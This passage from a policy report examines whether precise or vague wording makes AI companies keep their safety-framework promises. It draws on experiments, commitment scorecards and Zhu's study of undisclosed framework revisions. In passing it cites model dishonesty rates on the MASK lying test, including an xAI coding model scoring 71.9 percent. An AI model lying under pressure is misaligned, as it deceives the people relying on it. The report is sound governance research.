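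The rules also differed. Van Hoesel's specific rule banned selling overlapping policies, so anyone who sold them broke it. The 75 percent threshold separates two permitted treatments, and an executive can reach the preferred one by arguing about the inputs. In the lease case that Hunter and colleagues used, participants first had to judge whether a renewal option was such a bargain that the extra years should count. Anyone who decided it wasn't could apply the threshold faithfully and still get the preferred treatment.

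This would explain how a specific rule can remove excuses for the act it names while giving people an excuse for similar acts it doesn't name. On her University of Groningen page, *dr. L.B. (Laetitia) Mulder*, Mulder now describes specific rules as clearer guides that still "allow for self-interested rationalization of unethical acts".

Safety frameworks contain clauses of both kinds. A promise to publish a risk report by a certain date resembles the insurance ban, because the company either publishes the report or doesn't. A capability threshold is more like the 75 percent line, because the company must first decide what its test results mean.

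### Promises between players

Participants in the experiments above followed rules that someone else had written. Economists also study promises that people make themselves, in games where keeping a promise costs money.

Grubiak (2025) ran such a game with 254 students in *Promises, image concerns, and excuses*. In the main version, each player could keep £10 and leave a partner nothing, or give them both £6. Some pairs could first exchange promises to do their best to bring about the equal split. Players then had to finish a counting task to earn the right to choose. If they ran out of time, a computer picked one of the two splits at random.

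Some players had five minutes, far more than they needed, so a partner who received nothing could be almost certain that the player had chosen that outcome. Other players knew that the computer might cut them off at any moment, which gave them an excuse if their partner received nothing. The table shows how many of the players who finished the task chose the equal split.

| | No plausible excuse | Could blame the computer |
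|---|---|---|
| Pairs who had no chance to promise | 20.8% | 18.9% |
| Pairs who exchanged promises | 75.8% | 48.9% |

When players could use the computer as an excuse, the share of broken promises rose from 24.2 to 51.1 percent, though almost half the players still kept their promises. Vague wording may provide a similar excuse, but Grubiak varied only how easily a partner could trace a broken promise, not the wording, so this experiment doesn't test that directly.

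The table may also exaggerate the effect of promising, because players chose whether to promise. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* found that people who made promises acted more trustworthily than people who didn't, even when nobody received the promise. Yet average trustworthiness was no lower when players could send only messages without promises. The people who promised may already have been more trustworthy. *Promises on the go* (2023), a field study in a German student cafeteria, suggests that promising does affect behavior. In that study, 63 percent of participants kept a promise to return at least half of €4, though breaking it had no foreseeable consequences. In a group that made no promise, 22 percent returned money.

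Experiments on vague wording mostly measure trust and honesty. In *Watch your words*, Antinyan, Corazzini and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which one player can send a message to another, who then decides whether to let the sender control some money. Senders wrongly expected imprecise promises to raise the other player's expectations. A company may likewise overestimate how much trust it gains from a vague promise.

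However, forcing people to be precise can backfire. Wood (2022), in *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness*, studied senders who had a reason to mislead the receivers they were advising. When senders could use vague messages as well as precise ones, they were more accurate overall and receivers trusted them more. The messages conveyed information, not promises, so the result applies best to the parts of a framework that describe uncertain risks.

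In *(Dis)honesty and the Value of Transparency for Campaign Promises*, Lang and Schudy ran an experiment in which participants competed by making promises, as politicians do. When the researchers let others see whether a promise was kept, participants broke fewer promises but also promised less. Downs and colleagues' theory of treaties predicts this pattern.

### When the company writes the rule

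These findings apply more directly to a company's employees than to its leaders, because an engineer or middle manager usually can't rewrite the safety framework and has to answer to someone else. Van Hoesel's results suggest that a manager would be somewhat more willing to reprimand a colleague for skipping a test specified in the framework than for a vaguer lapse in responsibility.

Senior executives can choose, interpret and change the rules. Deciding on a standard before the temptation arises may not restrain them much. In the experiments in *Mis-Nudging Morality*, participants did some work and then could overpay themselves. Asking them beforehand what wage would be fair did not prevent overpayment, although asking in a more realistic way reduced it. Companies also write their thresholds before they know how much a delay will cost.

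None of the experiments let participants amend their rule and accept a penalty for doing so, as a company does when it revises a framework under criticism, so they can't show whether precise wording would lead executives to keep a costly promise or to rewrite it. The stakes were also tiny or imaginary, and participants mostly decided alone, whereas executives have colleagues who may object or help them find a justification.

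The lease experiments most closely resemble the situation of executives deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. But the finance officers expected regulators to question their decisions, whereas most AI companies interpret their own frameworks. Replacing thresholds with general standards could therefore remove a convenient cutoff without adding the fear of outside review that seems to have made the officers careful. The audit committee result suggests keeping the precise thresholds and strengthening the review of how executives apply them.

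## Scoring AI companies' conduct against their promises

The participants in those experiments faced small or imaginary stakes. Three groups of researchers have instead scored real AI companies against their public promises. Two groups looked mainly at whether the companies kept those promises, and the third looked only at what the companies had written.

### The White House commitments

Seven companies agreed to the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a program to detect insider threats, and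 whether it limits access to staff who need it.

Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, making 480 judgments each. They used only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 judgments (76 percent) and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the commitments.

On average, the companies satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent. The averages for the eight commitments varied just as widely.

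| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models and their risks | 7 | 64% |
| Prioritize research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
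| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |

The figure for model weights comes from the paper's abstract. The results section gives 22.9 percent, which includes full marks for Palantir because the company doesn't seem to develop frontier models. The abstract's lower figure, which includes a zero for Palantir, is more informative, since a company with no frontier model weights hasn't shown that it keeps a promise to protect them. Excluding Palantir gives 18 percent.

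Automatic passes also inflate the highest score, which is for the labeling commitment. Half the companies passed it automatically because they don't make models that produce audio or images. The eight that do averaged about 84 percent. Without all the automatic passes, including Palantir's, the overall average falls from 53 to about 50 percent.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish such evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Anthropic got no credit for limiting access to its weights because its safety framework described tools for managing access but didn't specifically mention the weights. The low score for security may therefore reflect secrecy as well as poor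 security.

Companies could also argue that some of the commitments never applied to them. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any released at the time, and the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. In both cases, Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model.

Some companies may also have received credit for things they were already doing. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the early signers' practices already fit the commitments better.

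### Precise and vague promises in the same study

The White House text sets no deadlines for these practices and doesn't define satisfactory conduct, so none of the indicators is fully specific. But some name a concrete practice, while others name only a goal. The table compares ten indicators and leaves out Palantir's automatic credits.

| Indicator | Wording | Companies credited, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
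| Report what the model can do | Concrete | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | Concrete | 15 |
| Report safety evaluations | Concrete | 5 |
| Report the results of adversarial testing | Concrete | 5 |
| Limit access to weights to staff who need it | Concrete | 3 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | Concrete | 1 |
| Advance AI safety research | Vague | 12 |
| Protect children | Vague | 11 |
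| Advance privacy | Vague | 10 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Vague | 2 |

Companies scored higher on many of the vague promises than on the concrete ones, but the scores may overstate how well they kept the vague ones. They earned 69 percent of the available credits for safety research, children and privacy, compared with 17 percent for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step toward a vague goal, provided the step met a minimum standard, even if the company also worked against the goal. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

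The promise to empower trust and safety teams comes from the same sentence as the other three vague promises, but only Google and Inflection AI got credit for it. The researchers looked for a clearly identified team with adequate resources or the authority to address risks. If they had set a similarly demanding test for protecting children, fewer companies might have passed. A company's score on a vague promise therefore depends heavily on the standard the scorer sets.

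Companies' scores also vary widely across the concrete indicators. All 16 companies described their model's abilities, but only 5 reported safety evaluations, even though the two are about equally easy to check. Wang and colleagues note that market forces clearly encourage companies to report capabilities. Safety evaluations take work and may produce embarrassing results.

The scores for sharing information show a similar pattern. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Seven belonged to a forum that, on the available evidence, shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

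This suggests that a company's commercial interests affect follow-through at least as much as the wording does. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to compare precise and vague promises that burden companies about equally, and this study doesn't measure that burden. Wang and colleagues still recommend precise commitments that state what evidence would show they had been met, partly because their own work was so hard without them.

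### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework was much easier to score because it had a deadline, the start of the summit in France on February 10, 2025. METR's March 2025 list shows what the sixteen original signatories had produced.

| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
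| A draft framework | xAI |
| A related document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

So at most nine of the sixteen met the deadline with more than a draft. Of the four companies that joined later, Magic and NVIDIA had published frameworks, while 01.AI and Minimax had not. The latecomers may have had little time, since the UK and Republic of Korea governments added names to the official list only three days before the deadline. But according to a version of *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* from after February 2026, all six companies that had published nothing by the deadline still hadn't.

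The deadline probably prompted some companies to act. METR (2025) counted twelve frameworks by March 2025, including xAI's draft. Anthropic already had one before the Seoul summit, so the deadline didn't require it to publish anything new. For companies without a framework, the deadline created a visible obligation. Most of them met it, and those that published nothing faced no formal penalty. But publishing a document is much easier than delaying a model, so this is weak evidence that a company would keep a harder promise just because it has a date.

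It is harder to judge whether the frameworks contained what the companies had promised. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' text calls for thresholds, an explanation of how the company chose them, and specific examples of intolerable risk. The text also says it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen companies on these commitments shortly after the summit. It found that ten had failed to fulfill at least one component, including Meta, which had published a framework. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus. It also found risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies.

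Nine companies had published a framework, but by this count only six had fulfilled the whole commitment. This fits Burnat and Davidson's model, which predicts that companies will do the part outsiders can easily see and less of the rest. The evidence is limited, though, because the grades depend on one organization's judgment of what the Seoul text required.

### How xAI missed its own deadline

On the day of the deadline, xAI (2025) published an eight-page document marked as a draft. It would apply only to "future models not currently in development", so it didn't cover the models xAI was already selling or building. Many of its thresholds were placeholders, such as "X%" on a test of practical virology skills, with 15 percent given as an example. xAI wrote that it planned to release an updated version within three months.

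That gave xAI a new deadline of May 10, which it also missed, according to Midas Project findings reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025). This was a stricter test than the Seoul deadline in one respect, because xAI had chosen both the date and the task. The precise date let a small nonprofit identify the lapse at once and a reporter write about it within days, but it didn't make xAI publish on time.

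The final version is dated August 20, 2025, more than three months after xAI's own deadline and six months after the one set in Seoul. It extended the framework to xAI's current models and replaced the placeholders with two firm numerical limits (xAI, 2025). Before release, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. Its dishonesty rate must also be below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

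The second number is precise but lenient, since a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would pass. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the test is also almost unrelated to the catastrophic risks it is supposed to address. The threshold therefore meets the formal request for a measurable limit, but it isn't clear that it constrains anything.

Other passages became weaker. In the draft, xAI wrote that if it learned of an imminent and significantly harmful event, it "would immediately notify" the relevant law enforcement agencies. In the final version, it "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted. The draft also gave example thresholds for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, none of which became a firm limit. After the extra months, xAI had a framework that covered more models and set two real thresholds, but committed the company to less in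 an emergency. xAI (2026) has since renamed the framework, and the most recent version is dated June 30, 2026.

### Scores for the frameworks themselves

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* examines the companies' written commitments in more detail. SaferAI, which produced it, drew its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Researchers scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, giving "we will" a higher score than "we may consider". The study therefore comes closer than the White House scores to measuring how specific and firm a company's commitments are.

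The twelve companies scored between 8 percent (Cohere) and 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI came second with 33 percent and G42 third with 24, though SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Scores are low partly because the standard demands practices that other industries built up over decades, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop them. But a company that matched the highest score on each criterion would get 54 percent, so most could do much better by copying what others already do.

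Companies left themselves the most discretion over the actions that would be most burdensome. They often wrote that they "may consider" an action or would take it "as appropriate", even when the action was a pause in development. On the criterion for halting development when safeguards fall short, no company scored above 50 percent, and eight scored 25 percent or less. One of the four at 50 percent was xAI, which wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. Meta promised more clearly to stop, but only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the promise might never apply if a rival's model already enabled the same scenario.

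Companies were also unclear about who decides. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Without these details, outsiders can't tell who has the authority to stop a launch, or who checks afterward whether that person followed the framework.

Some companies wrote in detail about one subject and very little about others. Amazon spent nearly three pages on security measures, down to the encryption standards it uses, and scored 74 percent for them but only 18 percent overall. Naver promised to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold, and scored 90 percent for that schedule but 10 percent overall. Amazon's security measures include services from its existing cloud business, so its framework may describe current practice more than it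 commits the company to anything new. Downs and colleagues' theory would predict such precision where companies promise what they already do.

The scoring is disputable. According to the study, no company sets a measurable target for how well its safeguards must work, such as a limit on how often attackers get past them. But the final xAI framework sets a limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions, which looks like such a target.

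More importantly, these scores cover text and not conduct, so a company with good practices would score badly if its framework were short, and one could score well with an excellent framework that it ignored. The study illustrates the second possibility with Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 without a model card (a report on a model and its tests), although its framework mentioned sharing test results. Even this case is debatable, because the draft then in force said only that xAI "may publish" such information and excluded models already in development that February. The vague wording makes a breach hard to prove even when a document is obviously missing.

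Companies can also rank differently when they are scored on their written frameworks rather than their conduct. This study gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. Meta's framework was more explicit about some subjects, such as how a model might cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases that allow discretion. AI Lab Watch, which scores safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5.

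Framework scores can also go out of date quickly. The study scored Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company has since replaced. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments.

### Do companies with better frameworks keep more promises?

Eight companies appear in both the White House study and the framework study, so we can check whether companies with higher-scoring frameworks also scored higher on the White House commitments. Neither study includes this comparison, so the calculation below is new and uses their published scores. Tied companies share the average of their ranks.

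| Company | Framework score (rank) | White House score (rank) | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1) | 80% (2) | 1 |
| OpenAI | 33% (2) | 83% (1) | 1 |
| Meta | 21% (3) | 67% (5.5) | 6.25 |
| Google | 20% (4) | 77% (3) | 1 |
| Amazon | 18% (5.5) | 67% (5.5) | 0 |
| Microsoft | 18% (5.5) | 73% (4) | 2.25 |
| NVIDIA | 16% (7) | 50% (7) | 0 |
| Cohere | 8% (8) | 43% (8) | 0 |

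A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one reverses the other. The squared differences add up to 11.5, so for eight companies the correlation is:

1 − (6 × 11.5) / (8 × (8² − 1)) = 0.86

Correcting exactly for ties gives the same result to two decimal places. The automatic passes for labeling don't affect the result either, because all eight companies received full marks on that commitment. Companies with higher-scoring frameworks clearly tended to have higher White House scores, but there are several reasons to doubt that the frameworks caused this.

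One is membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety practices. The top six companies in the table all belonged to it, and NVIDIA and Cohere did not. Membership also raised a company's White House score, because Wang and colleagues counted it as evidence that the company shared information. Among the six members alone, the correlation falls to 0.66. Two unrelated rankings of six companies would agree at least that well about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence of a relationship.

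Size and disclosure habits could also produce the correlation. Google and Microsoft have far more people than Cohere to run tests, write policies and answer requests from governments. A company that publishes a lot will tend to score well in both studies even if its practices are ordinary, because the White House study credited only what companies disclosed and the framework study scored only what they wrote.

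The two scores also share some of their evidence, so the conduct score partly measures what companies have written. Wang and colleagues credited Anthropic with a program against insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned one. They credited OpenAI with advancing safety research because it had developed its safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework.

The version of Anthropic's framework that SaferAI scored also can't have caused the conduct in the White House evidence, because it dates from May 2025 and the evidence ends in December 2024, although an earlier version might have. A more informative study would follow the same companies over time to see whether their conduct changed after they made a particular promise more specific, and whether it changed back when they loosened the wording.

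## What happens to commitments when frameworks are revised

Companies often revise their safety frameworks, and each revision gives them a chance to weaken their earlier commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked individual commitments through twelve revisions and checked whether the companies disclosed the changes. It shows how well the details of a framework survive revision, but it doesn't examine how the companies behaved.

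### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks, along with whatever each company had published to explain its revisions. Seven companies had issued more than one version, which gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs in full.

For each commitment in the older version of a framework, Zhu recorded whether the company had retained, strengthened, weakened or removed it in the newer version, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. Commitments that appeared only in the newer version counted as additions. This produced 710 entries.

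A change is material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what happens as a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a commitment without changing its strength isn't. If a company strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

Zhu then asked what someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn. A change is announced if the account identifies it and its direction, even as part of a general class of changes. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment or its class but not what happened to it. Otherwise it is silent. The silent revision rate has two forms:

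strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision, for example, contained 32 material changes. Zhu coded 8 as announced, 11 as partially announced and 13 as silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 75 percent (24 of 32). The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 41 percent (13 of 32).

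Claude, a language model, made the first pass at coding the entries. Its developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu reviewed the doubtful entries, but no second person coded any independently. Two other Claude models later coded a sample of fifty entries. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but their agreement with Zhu on whether the company had announced a change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

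After Zhu's recheck, the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how generously the reader interprets a vague changelog.

### Companies weakened more commitments than they strengthened

The companies published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. The other four were all by xAI, which published no account of its revisions, so the rates below exclude them.

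| Kind of change | Number in all twelve revisions | Number in the eight with an account | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 230 | 187 | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 76 | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| Added | 173 | 151 | 62% | 27% |
| All material changes | 479 | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Leaving out the commitments that moved in both directions lowers the share to 70 percent.

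Neither figure includes the 173 additions, 57 of which came from Meta's 2026 revision. With the additions included, weakenings make up 48 percent of all material changes, so the frameworks gained many new promises while old ones grew weaker. But this count weights a new promise to describe a procedure the same as a lost promise to withhold a model, so it can't show whether a framework became stricter overall.

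On the strict reading, companies left 70 percent of weakenings undisclosed, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Weakenings were also more likely to go undisclosed within seven of the eight revisions, though some revisions contained very few strengthenings (OpenAI's had two). On the lenient reading, the difference almost disappears. Companies apparently mentioned the general area of a change about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings, but were less likely to state the direction of the change when it was a weakening.

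Zhu considers two explanations for why changelogs omit some changes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued after the Challenger space shuttle disaster that specialization keeps any one part of an organization from seeing all the ways the organization departs from its own rules. Similarly, staff who write a changelog may list the changes they had in mind and overlook others. That would explain the omissions, but not why they make the company look better. The second explanation, decoupling, predicts this pattern because an organization that wants to look responsible has more reason to publicize the commitments it adds than the ones it loosens. Zhu doesn't claim that anyone hid changes deliberately, since the staff who write changelogs may just be more enthusiastic about new features.

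The study also cannot show whether a strict rate of 64 percent is unusually high, because nobody has measured the rate for comparable documents in other industries. The rate depends on the unit counted, and it fell to 49 percent when Zhu counted sections of a framework instead of single commitments.

### How a promise loses its detail

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerns models that speed up AI research. The February 2025 version applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September 2025, the company changed this to a model that "has been used" to accelerate development substantially "from historical rates".

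The "2x" was only an example, but it gave outsiders some idea of what "substantially" meant. Without the dates, "historical rates" could come to include recent years of faster progress, which would raise the threshold. The new wording also omits "can", so on a literal reading a model that could double the pace of research wouldn't cross the threshold until someone had used it to do so. Google DeepMind's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened" but didn't mention that this one had become less precise, so Zhu coded the change as a partially announced weakening.

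In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. The April 2025 version has only a clause on third-party evaluation that leaves the decision to OpenAI. The company published a twelve-item changelog that does not mention this change.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found similar losses between the same two Google DeepMind versions and between xAI's February and August 2025 texts.

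| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews Google DeepMind's safety plans | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind's written arguments that a model is safe enough | The company "will" update them | The company "may" update them if it deems this necessary |
| Google DeepMind's monitoring after release | Draws on a list of sources, including incidents of misuse | "Post-market monitoring", with no list |
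| Outside testing of xAI's safeguards | A commitment to external testing | xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications |

The researchers lowered the companies' scores on the affected criteria, but they caution that a company can weaken its text without weakening its practice. Google DeepMind's councils may still meet, and a company may delete a number because it learned the number was wrong. If the company doesn't explain the change, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

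A week after xAI set a 50 percent limit on the MASK honesty test, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, according to the newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. A later model scored 49 percent, just under the limit. In June 2026 xAI replaced the limit with a general statement about judging whether each risk is acceptable. As with xAI's missed deadline, the precise commitment made the lapse visible but didn't prevent it. The new wording makes a similar lapse much harder to prove.

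### Do longer frameworks lose more?

If detail leads companies to make more commitments they later regret, longer frameworks might lose a larger share of their commitments when revised. Zhu doesn't report this share, so this report calculates it below from the paper's counts, measuring a framework's length by the number of commitments in its earlier version.

| Revision | Commitments in the earlier version | Weakened, removed or relocated | Share |
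|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 73 | 47 | 64% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 69 | 56 | 81% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 49 | 11 | 22% |
| xAI, June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 50% |
| xAI, December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 2% |
| xAI, August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 40% |
| xAI, February 2025 | 42 | 1 | 2% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 41 | 30 | 73% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 40 | 9 | 23% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 39 | 6 | 15% |
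| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 33 | 17 | 52% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 17 | 11 | 65% |
| All twelve | 536 | 230 | 43% |

Companies weakened 43 percent of the commitments in the earlier versions of their frameworks and strengthened about 14 percent. The rank correlation between the number of commitments in a framework and the share weakened is only 0.04, so there is practically no sign that companies weaken a larger share of the commitments in longer frameworks.

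Twelve revisions are too few to settle the question, and the result depends on which ones we include. Without xAI's four and Naver's, whose earlier version Zhu had only as a summary page, the correlation rises to 0.5. But two unrelated rankings of the remaining seven would agree at least that well more than one time in ten. Anthropic's two revisions also strongly affect the result. They weakened 73 percent of the earlier commitments, compared with 32 percent in the other ten, and this difference may reflect something about Anthropic rather than about length. The gaps between versions range from ten days to about two years, so some companies had far more time to reconsider.

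Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret, because frameworks that score badly on this measure may just have started out more specific. A company can weaken a precise promise by deleting a number or a name, but a promise to act responsibly contains almost nothing to delete. The study also includes no short statements of principle, so it can't show whether they would have lasted longer.

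Zhu also does not record how soon each promise would have become expensive to keep, which should prompt a revision under the break-even model. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its model Astra neared a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. The timing fits the break-even model, but a company in that position might also want stricter rules.

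### Four companies loosened their pause pledges

Because pause commitments are so hard to keep, what happens to them matters more than the average across commitments. The summer 2026 AI Safety Index, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped theirs. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered.

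The companies' own texts are better evidence than the panel's grades, which reflect much besides revisions. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic received the highest grade for its framework, a B-minus. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns.

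Those texts mostly support the panel, though the changes differ in size. Anthropic's promise to delay now depends on what its competitors do. OpenAI now allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. Under its September 2025 version, Google DeepMind can consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes escape clauses of this kind in some companies' frameworks. If several companies adopt such clauses, one careless release could loosen the requirements for all of those companies.

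Meta's case is less clear. Meta changed the heading of its rule for models it rates as high-risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But staff already had to reduce the risk to a moderate level under the old rule, and the new rule allows release only if safeguards have reduced it to that level and there is strong evidence that those safeguards withstand attack. Zhu counted this as a weakening that also strengthened the commitment in some respects.

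Zhu coded several of these changes as announced: Meta's, OpenAI's clause about other developers, and Anthropic's 2026 retreat from unilateral pauses. On the strict reading, 53 percent of changes to what a company must do after a test result were silent, compared with 78 percent of changes to governance, such as who makes a decision. Companies may announce the first kind more often because they expect journalists to notice the loss of a pause pledge but not of a committee.

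However, Anthropic did not announce an earlier change to its pause pledge. In October 2024, the company replaced its 2023 pledge with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account.

### What a redline adds

A changelog lists the changes a company chooses to mention, while a redline marks every insertion and deletion in the new version, so the company can't omit a change by oversight or by choice. Among the companies Zhu studied, only Anthropic publishes redlines, and it did so for five of the eight revisions in Zhu's list. Anthropic posts one beside each version of its policy from 3.1 to 3.4.

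To test how much a redline helps, Zhu traced the changes from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's framework. Of 61 commitments, Anthropic weakened four and added one. The redline marked all five changes, but on the strict reading, the version history and changelog published with it didn't disclose two of them. The redline also marked routine edits, such as a new date, without indicating which edits were material. Nothing Anthropic published stated the direction of two of the five changes, so readers had to work it out.

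Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, in February 2026. It explained its reasons in more than 14,000 words but, on the strict reading, left 58 of the 86 material changes (67%) unacknowledged. Google DeepMind's April 2026 changelog had six items and 358 words, and left 13 of 27 (48%) unacknowledged. A long explanation of a revision can therefore lack specifics, as a long framework can.

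Across the eight revisions with an account, the strict rate tended to be lower when the company listed more items (a rank correlation of −0.58). The correlation with the account's word count was weaker (−0.24). This is weak support for itemized lists, because the correlation nearly disappears (−0.13) when it uses the number of items per change the account had to cover. Zhu recommends requiring companies to list every material change with its direction. California has required large developers to justify material changes since January 2026, but the strict rate was 67 percent in the five later revisions, compared with 60 percent in the three earlier ones.

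Readers also need the old text. Anthropic's separate document on how it complies with AI laws has a changelog covering four versions, but Zhu could not find the first three on the site that hosts it. By contrast, when Anthropic completes or substantially changes a goal in its safety roadmap, it archives the original wording and target date on a public page.

Companies can also change a framework without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed its framework from models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones to only those that exceed them.

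Some companies are willing to weaken a promise openly, as several did with their pause pledges. Publishing marked-up revisions and every past version of a framework does little to deter them unless customers, employees or regulators respond to the changes.

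## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. No other framework has been in force as long, so this one offers the longest record of whether a company keeps detailed promises as its models approach the thresholds. The policy seems to have forced some expensive work, but Anthropic also loosened or withdrew several specific promises, including the one that would have cost it the most.

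### A promise to define the next level

The 2023 version was unusually exact. It set the score on autonomy tasks that would move a model to ASL-3 (50 percent), how often Anthropic had to test its models, how much computing power to spend on drawing out their abilities, and how large a margin to leave below a threshold. If the required safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause. GovAI researchers Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company could loosen these restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe.

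Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended this text as a firm commitment. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and cited Anthropic's promise to work out, by the time it reached ASL-3, what would halt scaling after that. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes the exchange.

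Anthropic withdrew that promise on March 31, 2025. The promise is a good test of whether detail constrains behavior because it included both a task (defining the tests for ASL-4) and a deadline (before first training an ASL-3 model). In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explained that thresholds do not come in neat levels, so it would instead reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the entry for that day on its updates web page, Anthropic mentioned the new promise but not that it had withdrawn the old one.

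Within two months of withdrawing the promise, Anthropic was applying ASL-3 safeguards. Large models take months to train and test, so when it withdrew the promise, it had probably already begun training the first model that needed them.

It is still hard to call this a breach. The March revision supplied some of the missing detail, including a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. The deadline was also precise but depended on an event that only Anthropic could identify. The company could argue that it never trained an ASL-3 model, because it applied the safeguards as a precaution, without establishing that any model had crossed the threshold.

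### Four shortfalls in the first year

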